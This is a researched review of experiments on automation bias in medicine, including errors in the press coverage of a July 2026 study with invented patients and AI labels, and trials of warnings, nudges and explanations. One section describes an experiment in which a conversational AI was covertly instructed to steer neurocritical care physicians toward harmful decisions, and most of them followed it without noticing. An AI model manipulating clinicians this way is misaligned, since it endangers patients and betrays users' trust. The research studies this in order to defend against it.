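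The physicians saw the AI's label before they made each decision. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reversing that order helps. Participants judged criminal defendants instead of patients. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave an assessment that matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

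One group gave its judgment before seeing the AI's answer, and the second group gave its judgment afterwards. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66% of the first group agreed with the evidence, compared with 37% of the second. The first group then saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it to reach a final verdict. Only 43% of these verdicts were correct, compared with 34% of the second group's, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

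Of the 74 people who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 stayed with the evidence, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". Most of those who departed from the evidence therefore settled on a compromise between what they had read and what the AI told them.

*Putting a human in the loop* (2024), an experiment by other researchers, also found that people corrected errors only partially. Participants supervised an algorithm's estimates of how well people had performed. They changed 64% of the estimates with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest errors (at least 26 percentile points). When they changed the worst estimates, they moved them by less than 10 points on average.

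In the first courtroom experiment, seeing the AI's answer before judging also helped participants in the two cases where the AI was right. Of those who saw it first, 63% got both cases correct, compared with 35% of those who judged without it. A hospital that asked doctors to make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer might therefore lose some of the benefit of good advice.

That advantage did not reappear in a second experiment, with 260 participants and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. This time participants gave their own judgments as a probability of guilt from 0 to 100. In the cases the AI got wrong, when the evidence pointed to innocence, those who judged before seeing the AI's answer averaged 18, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Once everyone had seen the AI's answers, however, only about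 30% of each group reached the right verdict in all three of these cases.

Asking the physicians to judge first would have done little good in the task as designed, because they had no evidence for an independent opinion about a patient before seeing the label. They could have treated a first block of patients without labels to learn how well the drug worked in general. But unassisted practice did not protect the people who classified tissue samples, even though they had a clear rule and had already shown that they could apply it.

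## How the study was reported

The site News-Medical reprinted the journal's press text on 9 July 2026, the day the study came out, and ran a longer article on 13 July. Two Russian outlets covered the study that month. Ruslan Khusainov wrote a detailed account for the site Medical Insider on 10 July, *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (2026) ("Doctors kept trusting mistaken AI prompts despite the recovery data"). The newspaper Vek published *ИИ ошибся, но врачи поверили* (2026) ("The AI was wrong, but the doctors believed it") on 29 July, credited to its translation service. On 24 August the site Digital Health Insights published *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), which includes several comments from Vinas.

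Searches up to early December found neither the original press release nor any article by a large news organisation. Khusainov, Vek and Digital Health Insights quoted nobody from outside the research team. An independent statistician might have told readers that 60 patients were too few to prove the labels wrong.

Khusainov's article appeared the morning after publication, so its remarks from Vinas and Matute probably come from the press text. Vinas said that physicians in both experiments mostly trusted the AI's classification and had trouble using the feedback, and that in the second experiment they did not notice that the drug was useless. Matute said that people tend to assume a human can always keep an algorithm in check, but that doctors, like everyone else, may find it hard to consider evidence against a computer's recommendation. Both remarks match the paper, which also uses "recommendation"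 loosely to mean a label.

### An incident in which nobody was hurt

The most serious error is in *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making*, an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The entry's text, which is marked as AI-generated, classifies the study as an "AI incident", lists the type of harm as physical injury and lists the general public as the affected group. But the patients, disease, drug and AI in the study were all invented, and the only people involved were physicians completing an online task.

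The entry's explanation contradicts itself. It first refers to "potential harm" to patients, then concludes in the next sentence that the AI's use has led to harm, and adds that the risk is not just hypothetical. Vinas and colleagues were more careful, writing that believing in a useless treatment "would have important consequences in real life", for example if it replaced one that worked.

The same explanation rules out two milder categories, hazard and "complementary information". Either would have been more accurate, since neither requires that anyone was harmed. The category matters because anyone who uses the monitor to count injuries caused by AI would include this study. The page has a notice that the information should not be taken as the official view of the OECD or its member countries, but the notice does not keep the study out of such a count.

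The paper itself made some of this confusion likely. Its abstract says the physicians "interacted with an Artificial Intelligence system" that classified patients incorrectly. Vinas and colleagues call the AI fictitious only in the discussion, with one word in brackets. A person or program working from the abstract could easily conclude that a real system had misclassified patients. Khusainov and Digital Health Insights also wrote about the AI as if it existed. Vek, however, told its readers that the researchers had made up the classification.

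The OECD entry also calls the research "a study in Spain". The researchers work at Spanish universities, and the ethics board of one university approved the experiments, but the participants were anonymous English speakers recruited through an online platform. The article does not give the countries where they practised. Vek based an argument on the same mistake, citing Spain and Europe as developed health systems where doctors had nonetheless proved open to bias. The experiments provide no evidence about doctors in any particular country.

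### Wrong accounts of the physicians' mistake

Digital Health Insights wrote that physicians failed to notice that the treatment was useless "even when presented with evidence that their patients had not healed". But 70% of the patients in Experiment 2 healed, with or without the drug. The physicians mistakenly credited the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

This error changes the psychology being described. The physicians in the experiment saw patient after patient get better, and to realize that the drug didn't work, they had to notice that untreated patients were recovering just as often. A doctor who still praises a drug after seeing patient after patient stay ill is ignoring an obvious failure.

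The same article reports that the physicians "maintained that their adherence to the AI recommendations was mostly correct". The researchers asked them to rate the drug and, in Experiment 1, the AI, but not to assess or defend their own decisions.

Vinas's description of the first experiment is closer to the data. She told the site that physicians judged the drug "highly effective" for high-label patients and "moderately effective" for low-label patients. "Moderately effective" is accurate, since the average rating for low-label patients was 51 and the scale used those words at 50. "Highly effective" slightly overstates the average for high-label patients, which was 69.5, less than halfway from "moderately" to "completely" effective. The article adds that physicians made these judgments despite evidence to the contrary, which is misleading for the low-label group because the average judgment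 there was almost exactly right.

The newspaper Vek reported that patients in both groups of the first experiment recovered at the same rate. This was true only of patients who received the same treatment. Vek may have taken the error from the study's own discussion.

Vek also described the physicians as trusting the AI's "diagnoses", but the AI made none, since every patient had the same disease. A summary attached to the article for search engines and social media adds that the doctors did not notice a "substitution of data". That phrase suggests that someone had tampered with the recovery results the doctors saw, which were the only reliable information in the task.

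Several reports presented the study as a comparison between doctors and the public. Digital Health Insights concluded that physicians seemed no better than lay people at spotting "AI classification errors". The lay participants were not told about any AI, and their task differed in other ways, so the two groups' results are less comparable than the article suggests.

### Laziness and blind faith

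After quoting Vinas on causal illusions, Digital Health Insights explained the physicians' behaviour in its own words as "professional laziness". Vinas and colleagues do not use that phrase or a similar one. They report no measure of effort, such as the time physicians spent on each patient, and everyone whose data they analysed had correctly answered a question about the instructions. Even people who pay close attention can fall for a causal illusion, because noticing recoveries among treated patients is part of what produces it.

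The site did not mention a more charitable explanation in the paper, that physicians may have sensibly deferred to the AI because they knew nothing about the disease.

Vek called the behaviour "blind faith" and a "dangerous dependence" on algorithms. To support this, it reported that doctors sceptical of AI followed the false labels as often as their colleagues did. It presented this as a finding of the whole study, but the researchers measured attitudes to AI only in Experiment 1. If opinions of AI made no difference, that also counts against the newspaper's explanation, because physicians with more faith in AI should have followed the labels more often.

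One news aggregator wrongly stated that participants consistently rated the AI as reliable. Only the physicians in Experiment 1 rated its reliability, and their ratings varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale.

Vek also wrote that medical education and 10 to 13 years of experience (the samples' averages) had failed to protect the physicians. But the physicians might have made more mistakes without their training. The researchers would have needed an untrained group doing the same task to test whether education protects people, and a comparison of less and more experienced doctors to test whether experience does. They report no such comparison.

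The newspaper ended by asking what would happen in a real clinic if doctors could not spot an error even in a simplified experiment. But the researchers simplified the task by removing the information a doctor would normally use to catch a wrong classification, so the task was not necessarily easier. Real clinics have other difficulties, such as time pressure and results that arrive weeks later, so errors there could be easier or harder to notice.

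The lesson Vek draws for Russia has the same weakness. Its main example is a centre in Moscow where algorithms have helped analyse medical scans since 2020. Doctors there can check the algorithm against the scan, which was not possible in the experiments.

### What the better reports kept

The better reports described the participants as self-reported physicians, which matters because nobody checked their credentials. Khusainov did so and mentioned the extra questions the researchers used to confirm each participant's profession. He also correctly reported the recovery rates, the treatment rates and the ratings for the useless drug. The table shows which basic facts each report included.

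| | Khusainov | Vek | Digital Health Insights | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of physicians | 223 | Not given | Not given | "Over 200" |
| The patients were fictitious | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers invented the AI's labels | No | Yes | No | No |
| The physicians reported their own profession | Yes | No | No | No |
| They lacked the usual information about patients | Yes | Yes | No | No |
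| They may have deferred to the AI sensibly | Yes | No | No | No |

Khusainov warned that the study does not prove that doctors will always accept an AI's mistakes in a real hospital, and that it cannot identify the psychological cause of the behaviour. Both points are consistent with the paper. His summary of the narrower finding was that when doctors know very little, a computer's classification can affect both whom they treat and how well they think the treatment worked.

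Other writers probably left out many of the study's limits because the abstract omits them. It mentions that the patients were fictitious, but not that participants were recruited online, that their professions were unverified, or that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. Vinas and colleagues discuss these three limits only in the body of the paper.

None of the four accounts mentioned that the physicians did not know whether anyone had tested the AI. This matters in practice because a hospital manager could tell staff how well a new system has performed. The accounts also left out that the experiments had no group that received the same labels from a human. Without that fact, readers will naturally assume that the AI caused the problem, as most of the headlines imply.

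Digital Health Insights mentioned one limit of the study but misstated it. It wrote that the effect might be weaker in specialist fields that require constant adjustment of treatment, and that the researchers were more worried about general practice. Vinas and colleagues instead distinguish specialties by their training in clinical research, and they raise this difference only as a question for future studies.

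Even Khusainov credited the researchers with too much on remedies. He wrote that they see a need for rules to help specialists check algorithms independently, and listed three possible measures. Doctors could decide on a treatment before seeing the AI's answer, hospitals could regularly compare forecasts with outcomes, and software could warn when the two kept diverging. The paper mentions only the first, as an alternative design that researchers could compare with the usual one. The other two are reasonable, and an automatic comparison would spare doctors from keeping count in their heads, but they do not come from the study.

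Vek likewise reported that the researchers called for changes in how AI systems present information and how doctors can challenge it. Vinas and colleagues say only that the number of categories, the amount of explanation and the order of steps can affect how users respond. Their abstract ends with a more general call to evaluate patient classification systems critically.

### Vinas on training

In her comments to Digital Health Insights, Vinas put more weight on preparing doctors. She suggested "strategies and protocols that increase human critical thinking and detection of AI errors", and said that training in critical thinking had already proved effective against causal illusions. That claim rests on other research, since neither experiment with physicians included training. Such training also addresses only one of the physicians' two mistakes. Doctors who have learned to compare treated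 with untreated patients should be better at recognising a useless drug, but they could still accept a false label when there are too few patients to disprove it.

Vinas also said she was worried that "we are using AI without any prior training" and without fully understanding how it affects human decisions. In her view, people need to know when AI can improve their judgment and when they should not use it. The study did not test her view of how people are adopting AI. The researchers did not ask the physicians whether they had any training in AI, so the results cannot show whether those with training did better.

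She also noted that people classify one another without any formal system, often unconsciously, and that this can lead to discrimination. The site mentioned this only briefly, but it fits the earlier experiments, in which lay people treated and judged patients differently because of a false label that nobody had attributed to a machine.

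## Other experiments in which clinicians received wrong AI advice

The physicians in the July 2026 study had no medical facts to check the AI's labels against. Clinicians in most other experiments on wrong AI advice do have such facts but still miss many of the errors.

### Physicians trained to use AI

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. For each case, they could read a recommendation from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, or ignore it and use conventional references. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered.

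Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% for the group with flawed advice. The first group chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%.

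*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a usually fatal disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received. A careful reader could catch the mistake from either the antibodies or the missing test.

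The averages include the three cases without errors, so they understate the effect of the errors. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the errors lowered the share of correct diagnoses in the other three by about 29 percentage points. The physicians would still have been right in about three out of five of the cases with errors. Some probably never saw the errors, because only about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

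The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines two effects. Some physicians may have dropped a correct diagnosis because of the wrong advice. Others would have missed the diagnosis anyway, and lost only the help that good advice would have given them. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour separated these effects by first measuring clinicians' accuracy without AI. It tested 457 US clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below the unaided level when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. The fall was 9.1 points when explanations accompanied the predictions, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

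Bihorac also points out that everyone in the Pakistan trial took the course, so nobody can tell how much it helped. The physicians might have done worse without it. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

### An AI instructed to cause harm

The largest effect comes from an experiment in which the AI was instructed to mislead physicians. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) studied 225 physicians from 42 countries who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain and nerve conditions. The physicians made decisions about anonymised cases from their field while talking to an AI model. Without knowing it, each physician used the model under two sets of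 instructions, one telling it to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

Physicians made a harmful choice at 2% of the decision points that the researchers targeted when the AI had helpful instructions, and at 49% when it had harmful ones. The share of correct choices fell from 83% to 25%. With the harmful instructions, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 with the helpful instructions.

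Of the 190, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. The other 49 reported something unusual but had still made a harmful decision, although they may have become suspicious only afterwards. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

This experiment also lacked a group without AI, but losing the AI's help is unlikely to explain most of the result, because specialists working alone would hardly choose a harmful option half the time. More importantly, ordinary AI errors are not attempts to persuade. The planted errors in Pakistan were fixed pieces of text, whereas a model in conversation can respond to a physician's doubts. The 49% is therefore mainly a warning about sabotaged or badly misaligned systems, and it probably overstates the harm from a well-meant system that makes occasional mistakes.

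### Lay people, medical students and primary care physicians

A study led by Xuhai Xu of Columbia University, published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, seems to show that physicians can resist wrong advice. An earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the details.

The researchers showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Its correct answers raised people's accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation it gave, and its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by 15 to 21 points.

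In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They saw 12 photographs covering many skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. The AI was right about four times in five. When it was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise, which Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls a "firewall". In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch a bad explanation.

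But without AI, these physicians' first diagnosis was correct for only 11.5% of the photographs, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points, which is less than the lay people lost. Each physician saw only two or three wrong AI answers, so the whole group would have had about 40 correct diagnoses to lose. A physician who followed the AI from one wrong diagnosis to another would also have looked unaffected.

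*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot study with 50 general practitioners. Their correct diagnoses of skin lesions fell from 46% to 22% after they saw wrong AI output.

The physicians in Xu's study may also have resisted wrong advice partly because they were reluctant to accept any advice. The AI was right about 80% of the time, but with its help, the physicians' first answer was correct for only 33% of the photographs. They included the correct diagnosis among their three answers for about 60%. Many seem to have kept their own first choice and listed the AI's answer below it. This protects a doctor from the AI's mistakes, but it is under-reliance when the AI is right.

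The researchers also tested 320 medical students to compare people with different amounts of training on the same task. They called participants "deferential" if their final answers were correct only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, though the margin of error extends almost to a difference of zero.

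This measure mixes deference with lack of skill. To avoid being counted as deferential, participants had to get at least one diagnosis right when the AI was wrong, which is difficult for anyone who knows little about skin disease. At the physicians' average unaided accuracy, about three quarters of people who ignored the AI completely would still have been counted as deferential.

The same problem affects another result, which Zewe reports as showing that the most deferential users performed worst without AI. Some of that link follows from how deference was defined. Less skilled people may well rely more on AI, but to show this, researchers would have to count how often each person switched to the AI's wrong answer.

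### Nurses who learned whether the AI was right

Unlike the physicians in the July 2026 study, clinicians in most other experiments get no feedback, so they cannot learn from experience. Searches up to early December 2026 found only one other experiment that gave clinicians repeated feedback relevant to an AI's accuracy.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study of 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 vignettes with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. In 11 of the vignettes, the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated how much they trusted it. They then learned whether it was correct, and gained or lost ten points.

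| | July 2026 study | Choudhury and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 223 physicians | 59 nurses and 9 physicians |
| Cases per participant | 60 | 21 |
| What the AI supplied | A label | A diagnosis and a recommendation |
| Quality of the AI's output | Labels carried no information | Right in 10 of 21 cases |
| Information about the patient | The name of an invented disease | A short medical description |
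| Feedback after each case | Whether the patient recovered | Whether the AI was right |

The participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about 16% of the correct ones. They could partly tell the two apart. Before learning the answer, they rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings were about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations. They made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 48% for someone who accepted every recommendation and 52% for someone who rejected every one.

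The feedback does not seem to have made participants better at rejecting wrong advice. The AI was right in the first four cases and wrong in the fifth, where 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted its advice. Across the ten later errors, participants accepted the wrong advice 51% of the time. Feedback may still have had an effect, because the later cases may have been harder and the order of correct and wrong advice was nearly fixed. A group without feedback would have provided a better test.

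Trust declined over the session in one of the researchers' two sets of vignettes but not in the other. Choudhury and colleagues cite earlier research on repeated use that also had mixed results. In one study, people's trust in a more accurate AI grew as they used it. In another, trust sometimes fell even as the system became more reliable, and people who had seen it perform poorly were slow to trust it again.

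The feedback in this study was much easier to interpret than the recoveries in the July 2026 study. An AI that is right 90% of the time would make 11 or more mistakes in 21 cases less than once in 500,000 attempts, so by the end the participants had overwhelming evidence that this AI was unreliable. In the July study, the recovery data that an average physician saw barely changed the odds that the labels were valid.

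Even after the participants had learned that this AI was right about half the time, they still had to judge each case themselves to tell which of its answers were wrong. Many of their later mistakes may therefore reflect gaps in diagnostic knowledge more than misplaced trust. Nurses do not usually make medical diagnoses, and Choudhury and colleagues say the task was not meant to test whether they could.

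The study shares weaknesses with the July one. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their credentials. The researchers did not preregister their analysis. In one set of vignettes, participants had only 45 seconds to answer, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers raises the share of wrong advice accepted only slightly, to 52%.

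A more informative experiment would combine the two designs. Physicians would read proper medical cases and decide with an AI's help, but only some would then learn how the patients fared. Researchers could then measure whether seeing outcomes helps doctors catch a faulty AI when they also have medical knowledge to use.

### Whether advice has more influence when it comes from AI

The July 2026 study did not show whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI. Experiments that vary the stated source of advice suggest that clinicians follow AI advice about as much as human advice.

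The most recent experiment is a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, which the site Bioengineer.org covered in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought the advice came from. Similar adoption rates don't show how well physicians filter out bad advice, since they could be equally careful or careless with both sources.

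The 2021 chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues included wrong advice. The stated source of the advice did not significantly affect accuracy among radiologists (p = 0.18) or other physicians (p = 0.08), but this finding is less certain for the other physicians, for whom a modest difference remains possible.

Patients may react differently from clinicians. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), researchers gave 2,280 people medical advice that supposedly came from an AI, a physician, or both. The participants were biased against advice that involved AI, even when they were told a physician had supervised it. They judged the advice as recipients, whereas the clinicians in the other experiments were deciding what to do with it.

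If the stated source makes little difference to clinicians, a colleague's false labels would probably have misled the physicians in the July study too. This is not certain, because Gaube's participants could look at the X-ray, while the physicians in the July study had only the label. The reputation of whoever supplied the label may matter more when there is no other evidence.

Even if clinicians trust AI and human advice equally, AI could mislead them more often in practice because its advice may arrive earlier. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually consult a colleague after an initial look at the case. An automated system may show its answer first, and the physician then looks for evidence that supports it. Xu and colleagues found some support for this concern. Among physicians who received written explanations from a language model, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage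 points higher when the AI's answer came first.

Gaube and colleagues also observed that physicians could not discuss a case with an automated system as they could with a colleague. That was true of most systems in 2021. Physicians can now question a chatbot at length, but Barrit and colleagues show that the conversation itself can mislead them.

### Where expertise protected clinicians

Clinicians with more expertise are often more accurate after bad advice, but expertise does not reliably reduce how much the advice lowers their accuracy. For example, Gaube and colleagues compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. According to the published figures, radiologists made the right diagnosis in about 50% of cases with wrong advice and roughly 90% with correct advice. The other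 physicians did so in about 38% and 75%. Accuracy was therefore about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice for the radiologists and about 38 points lower for the other physicians.

The radiologists recognised bad advice more clearly than the other physicians did. They rated wrong advice lower than correct advice by a margin two and a half times as large, but this did not reduce the gap in their own accuracy. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study also trusted wrong recommendations less, but still accepted half of them.

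Gaube and colleagues also describe some physicians as consistently susceptible to wrong advice, but their data contain little evidence that some doctors are reliably more susceptible than others. Each physician received wrong advice only twice. About 28% of radiologists were wrong both times, and another 28% were right both times. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of catching an error, luck alone would put about a quarter of them in each group. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times, while the same calculation gives 39% and 14%.

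Years in practice seem to offer less protection against wrong AI advice than skill at the particular task. Barrit and colleagues found no clear benefit from clinical experience, even though their physicians were working in their own field. In the pilot by Micocci and colleagues, the general practitioners who resisted the AI's errors were more likely to regularly use a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, but only about five of the 50 doctors resisted, so the finding is suggestive at best. Choudhury and colleagues found that trust ratings differed more between correct and wrong recommendations among participants with more than ten years' experience. The researchers regard this as a hypothesis for later studies, and it does not show that experienced clinicians rejected more of the errors.

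Specialists may do better when they can answer the question quickly themselves. Choudhury and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists classified dermatology images. They followed correct advice more than wrong advice, and generally relied more on their own judgment than on the AI. A dermatologist can form an opinion of a familiar kind of image at once and compare it with the AI's. The neurocritical care specialists had to make a series of linked decisions, with the AI involved throughout.

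Whether an expert catches an error also depends on where it is. In Gaube's experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often overlook disease. Physicians who accepted the advice had little reason to look there. In the July 2026 study, the evidence people tend to overlook was the recovery of untreated patients, and more medical knowledge would not have drawn a physician's attention to it.

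## Ways of helping clinicians catch AI errors

A remedy for over-reliance can do harm if it also makes clinicians reject correct advice. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. If a warning leads doctors to reject an additional fifth of the 20 wrong answers, it prevents up to four errors. If it also leads them to reject an additional tenth of the 80 right answers, it causes up to eight. Trials therefore have to measure both effects separately, because a single combined score can hide the errors the warning causes.

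### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. In 2026 Vicente and Matute tested this on students and online participants with their tissue-sample task, in which the AI is always wrong about one kind of sample. In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. In the other two experiments, half of those who used the AI read a general notice that such systems can be biased and make errors.

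The table gives the error rates for the samples the AI got wrong and for the mirror-image samples (with the proportions of dark and light cells swapped) that it got right.

| Experiment and information given | AI wrong | AI right | First kind of sample, after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nothing | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
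| 2: nothing | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 3: nothing | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |

Stating the error rate worked better than saying nothing, although the difference was statistically reliable only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but, with the same wording, made almost no difference in the third. Vicente and Matute cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which people who had read about an AI's limitations still followed its wrong advice.

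When the AI was right, the warnings raised errors by at most two percentage points. In the third experiment, people without AI misclassified 13% of the samples the AI got right, compared with 5% for the warned group, so the warned group kept most of the benefit of good advice. But these participants could respond to a warning by looking more closely at the picture. The physicians in the July 2026 study had nothing to look at besides the AI's labels, so a warning could only have made them trust every label less.

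### A second opinion from other AI models

A general warning applies equally to every case, whereas *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, tested a signal about each piece of advice. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the recommendations. Participants needed at least ten hours of training in language models, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, a copy of the registry entry.

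The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also received a nudge, a prompt that steers people's attention without restricting their choices. It had two parts:

- A statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to give physicians a realistic expectation before they judged its advice.
- A rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the mean from three language models of different families.

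Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The trial cannot show which of the nudge's two parts helped, because the same physicians received both.

The score covers the three cases with wrong advice and the three with right advice. If the nudge changed nothing when ChatGPT was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when ChatGPT was wrong. If it also made physicians discard some good advice, the gain in the wrong-advice cases must have been larger. The difference between the two kinds of cases matters because real systems usually err less than half the time. With errors in one case out of ten, a 15-point gain in those cases adds only 1.5 points overall, and an average loss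 of two points in the other nine would more than cancel it.

The errors in the trial may also have been unusually easy for other models to spot, since the researchers planted them. When a language model makes an error on its own, another model with similar training data may make the same mistake and show a green light. The July 2026 task provided no medical facts to go on, so the three models would have had no basis for a rating.

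### Explanations

If an AI gives its reasons, a clinician should in principle be able to check them and reject bad advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this with 257 medical students in Wuhan, China. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs according to how likely each was to be the right choice, then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. The advice was right in about 73% of cases, while the students had averaged 62% on similar questions without help.

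The researchers randomly assigned students to see either one recommended drug or the AI's top two with a probability for each. They also randomized whether the advice came with an explanation. The table shows the average number of points, out of 100, that students gave the right drug in the end.

| What the students saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
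| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7 | 18.2 | 67.7 |
| One drug, with explanation | 95.6 | 7.3 | 72.1 |
| Two drugs with probabilities, with explanation | 91.7 | 11.6 | 70.4 |

Across both formats, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, accuracy rose by 3.3 points overall.

Khanna and colleagues think explanations work in both directions because a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. Readers nevertheless take a good explanation as a sign that the answer is correct. The researchers' model can be written as

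new odds = old odds × (0.73 ÷ 0.0675) × persuasiveness

The odds here are the odds that the recommended drug is right. The AI picks the right drug with probability 0.73 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.27/4, or 0.0675. A persuasiveness of 1 means the explanation doesn't change the odds. If a student gives drug B a 30% chance and the AI then recommends it, the student should be about 82% sure of B. If a fluent explanation doubles the odds, the student becomes 90% sure, whether or not B is right.

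Wrong advice hurt students most when they had started with the right answer. They ended up giving the right drug an average of only 36 points when the AI gave no explanation and 21 when it gave one. Explanations helped most when the student was wrong and the AI was right, raising the average from 75 to 88. They did not make students reject correct advice, but they also increased trust in wrong advice.

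Without explanations, showing probabilities improved accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and reduced it by about 3 when the AI was right. The AI was right nearly three times as often, so the gain and the loss almost cancelled out. Khanna and colleagues write that probabilities made explanations more harmful, because explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without. But that difference is within the margin of error, and students who saw both probabilities and an explanation still did better when the AI was wrong than those who saw an explanation with a single drug.

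The participants, often called physicians in the paper, were medical students in their fourth to sixth year. Explanations have had mixed results with qualified clinicians. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, explanations did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy, but DHInsights reports that the physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right. In Jabbour's 2023 study, explanations only slightly reduced the harm from biased predictions. A 2024 meta-analysis cited by Vicente and Matute found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together.

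Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations selectively, for example only when the AI is very confident or the user is less skilled. They calculated from their data that this would do more good than explaining everything, but such a calculation is weaker evidence than a trial of the policy.

### Training in critical thinking

Vinas recommends training in critical thinking, and there is good evidence that it weakens causal illusions in school pupils and students. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) describes the first such trial, which Itxaso Barberia and colleagues published in 2013. It involved 62 adolescents at a technology and robotics summer camp. In a session of about 80 minutes, instructors persuaded the trained group that a small piece of ferrite improved their physical and mental abilities. They then revealed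 the trick and explained how a fair test, comparing results with and without the ferrite, would have exposed it. Afterwards the adolescents did a version of the task with fictitious patients. The trained group believed less strongly than the untrained group that a useless drug worked, and both groups judged a working drug accurately.

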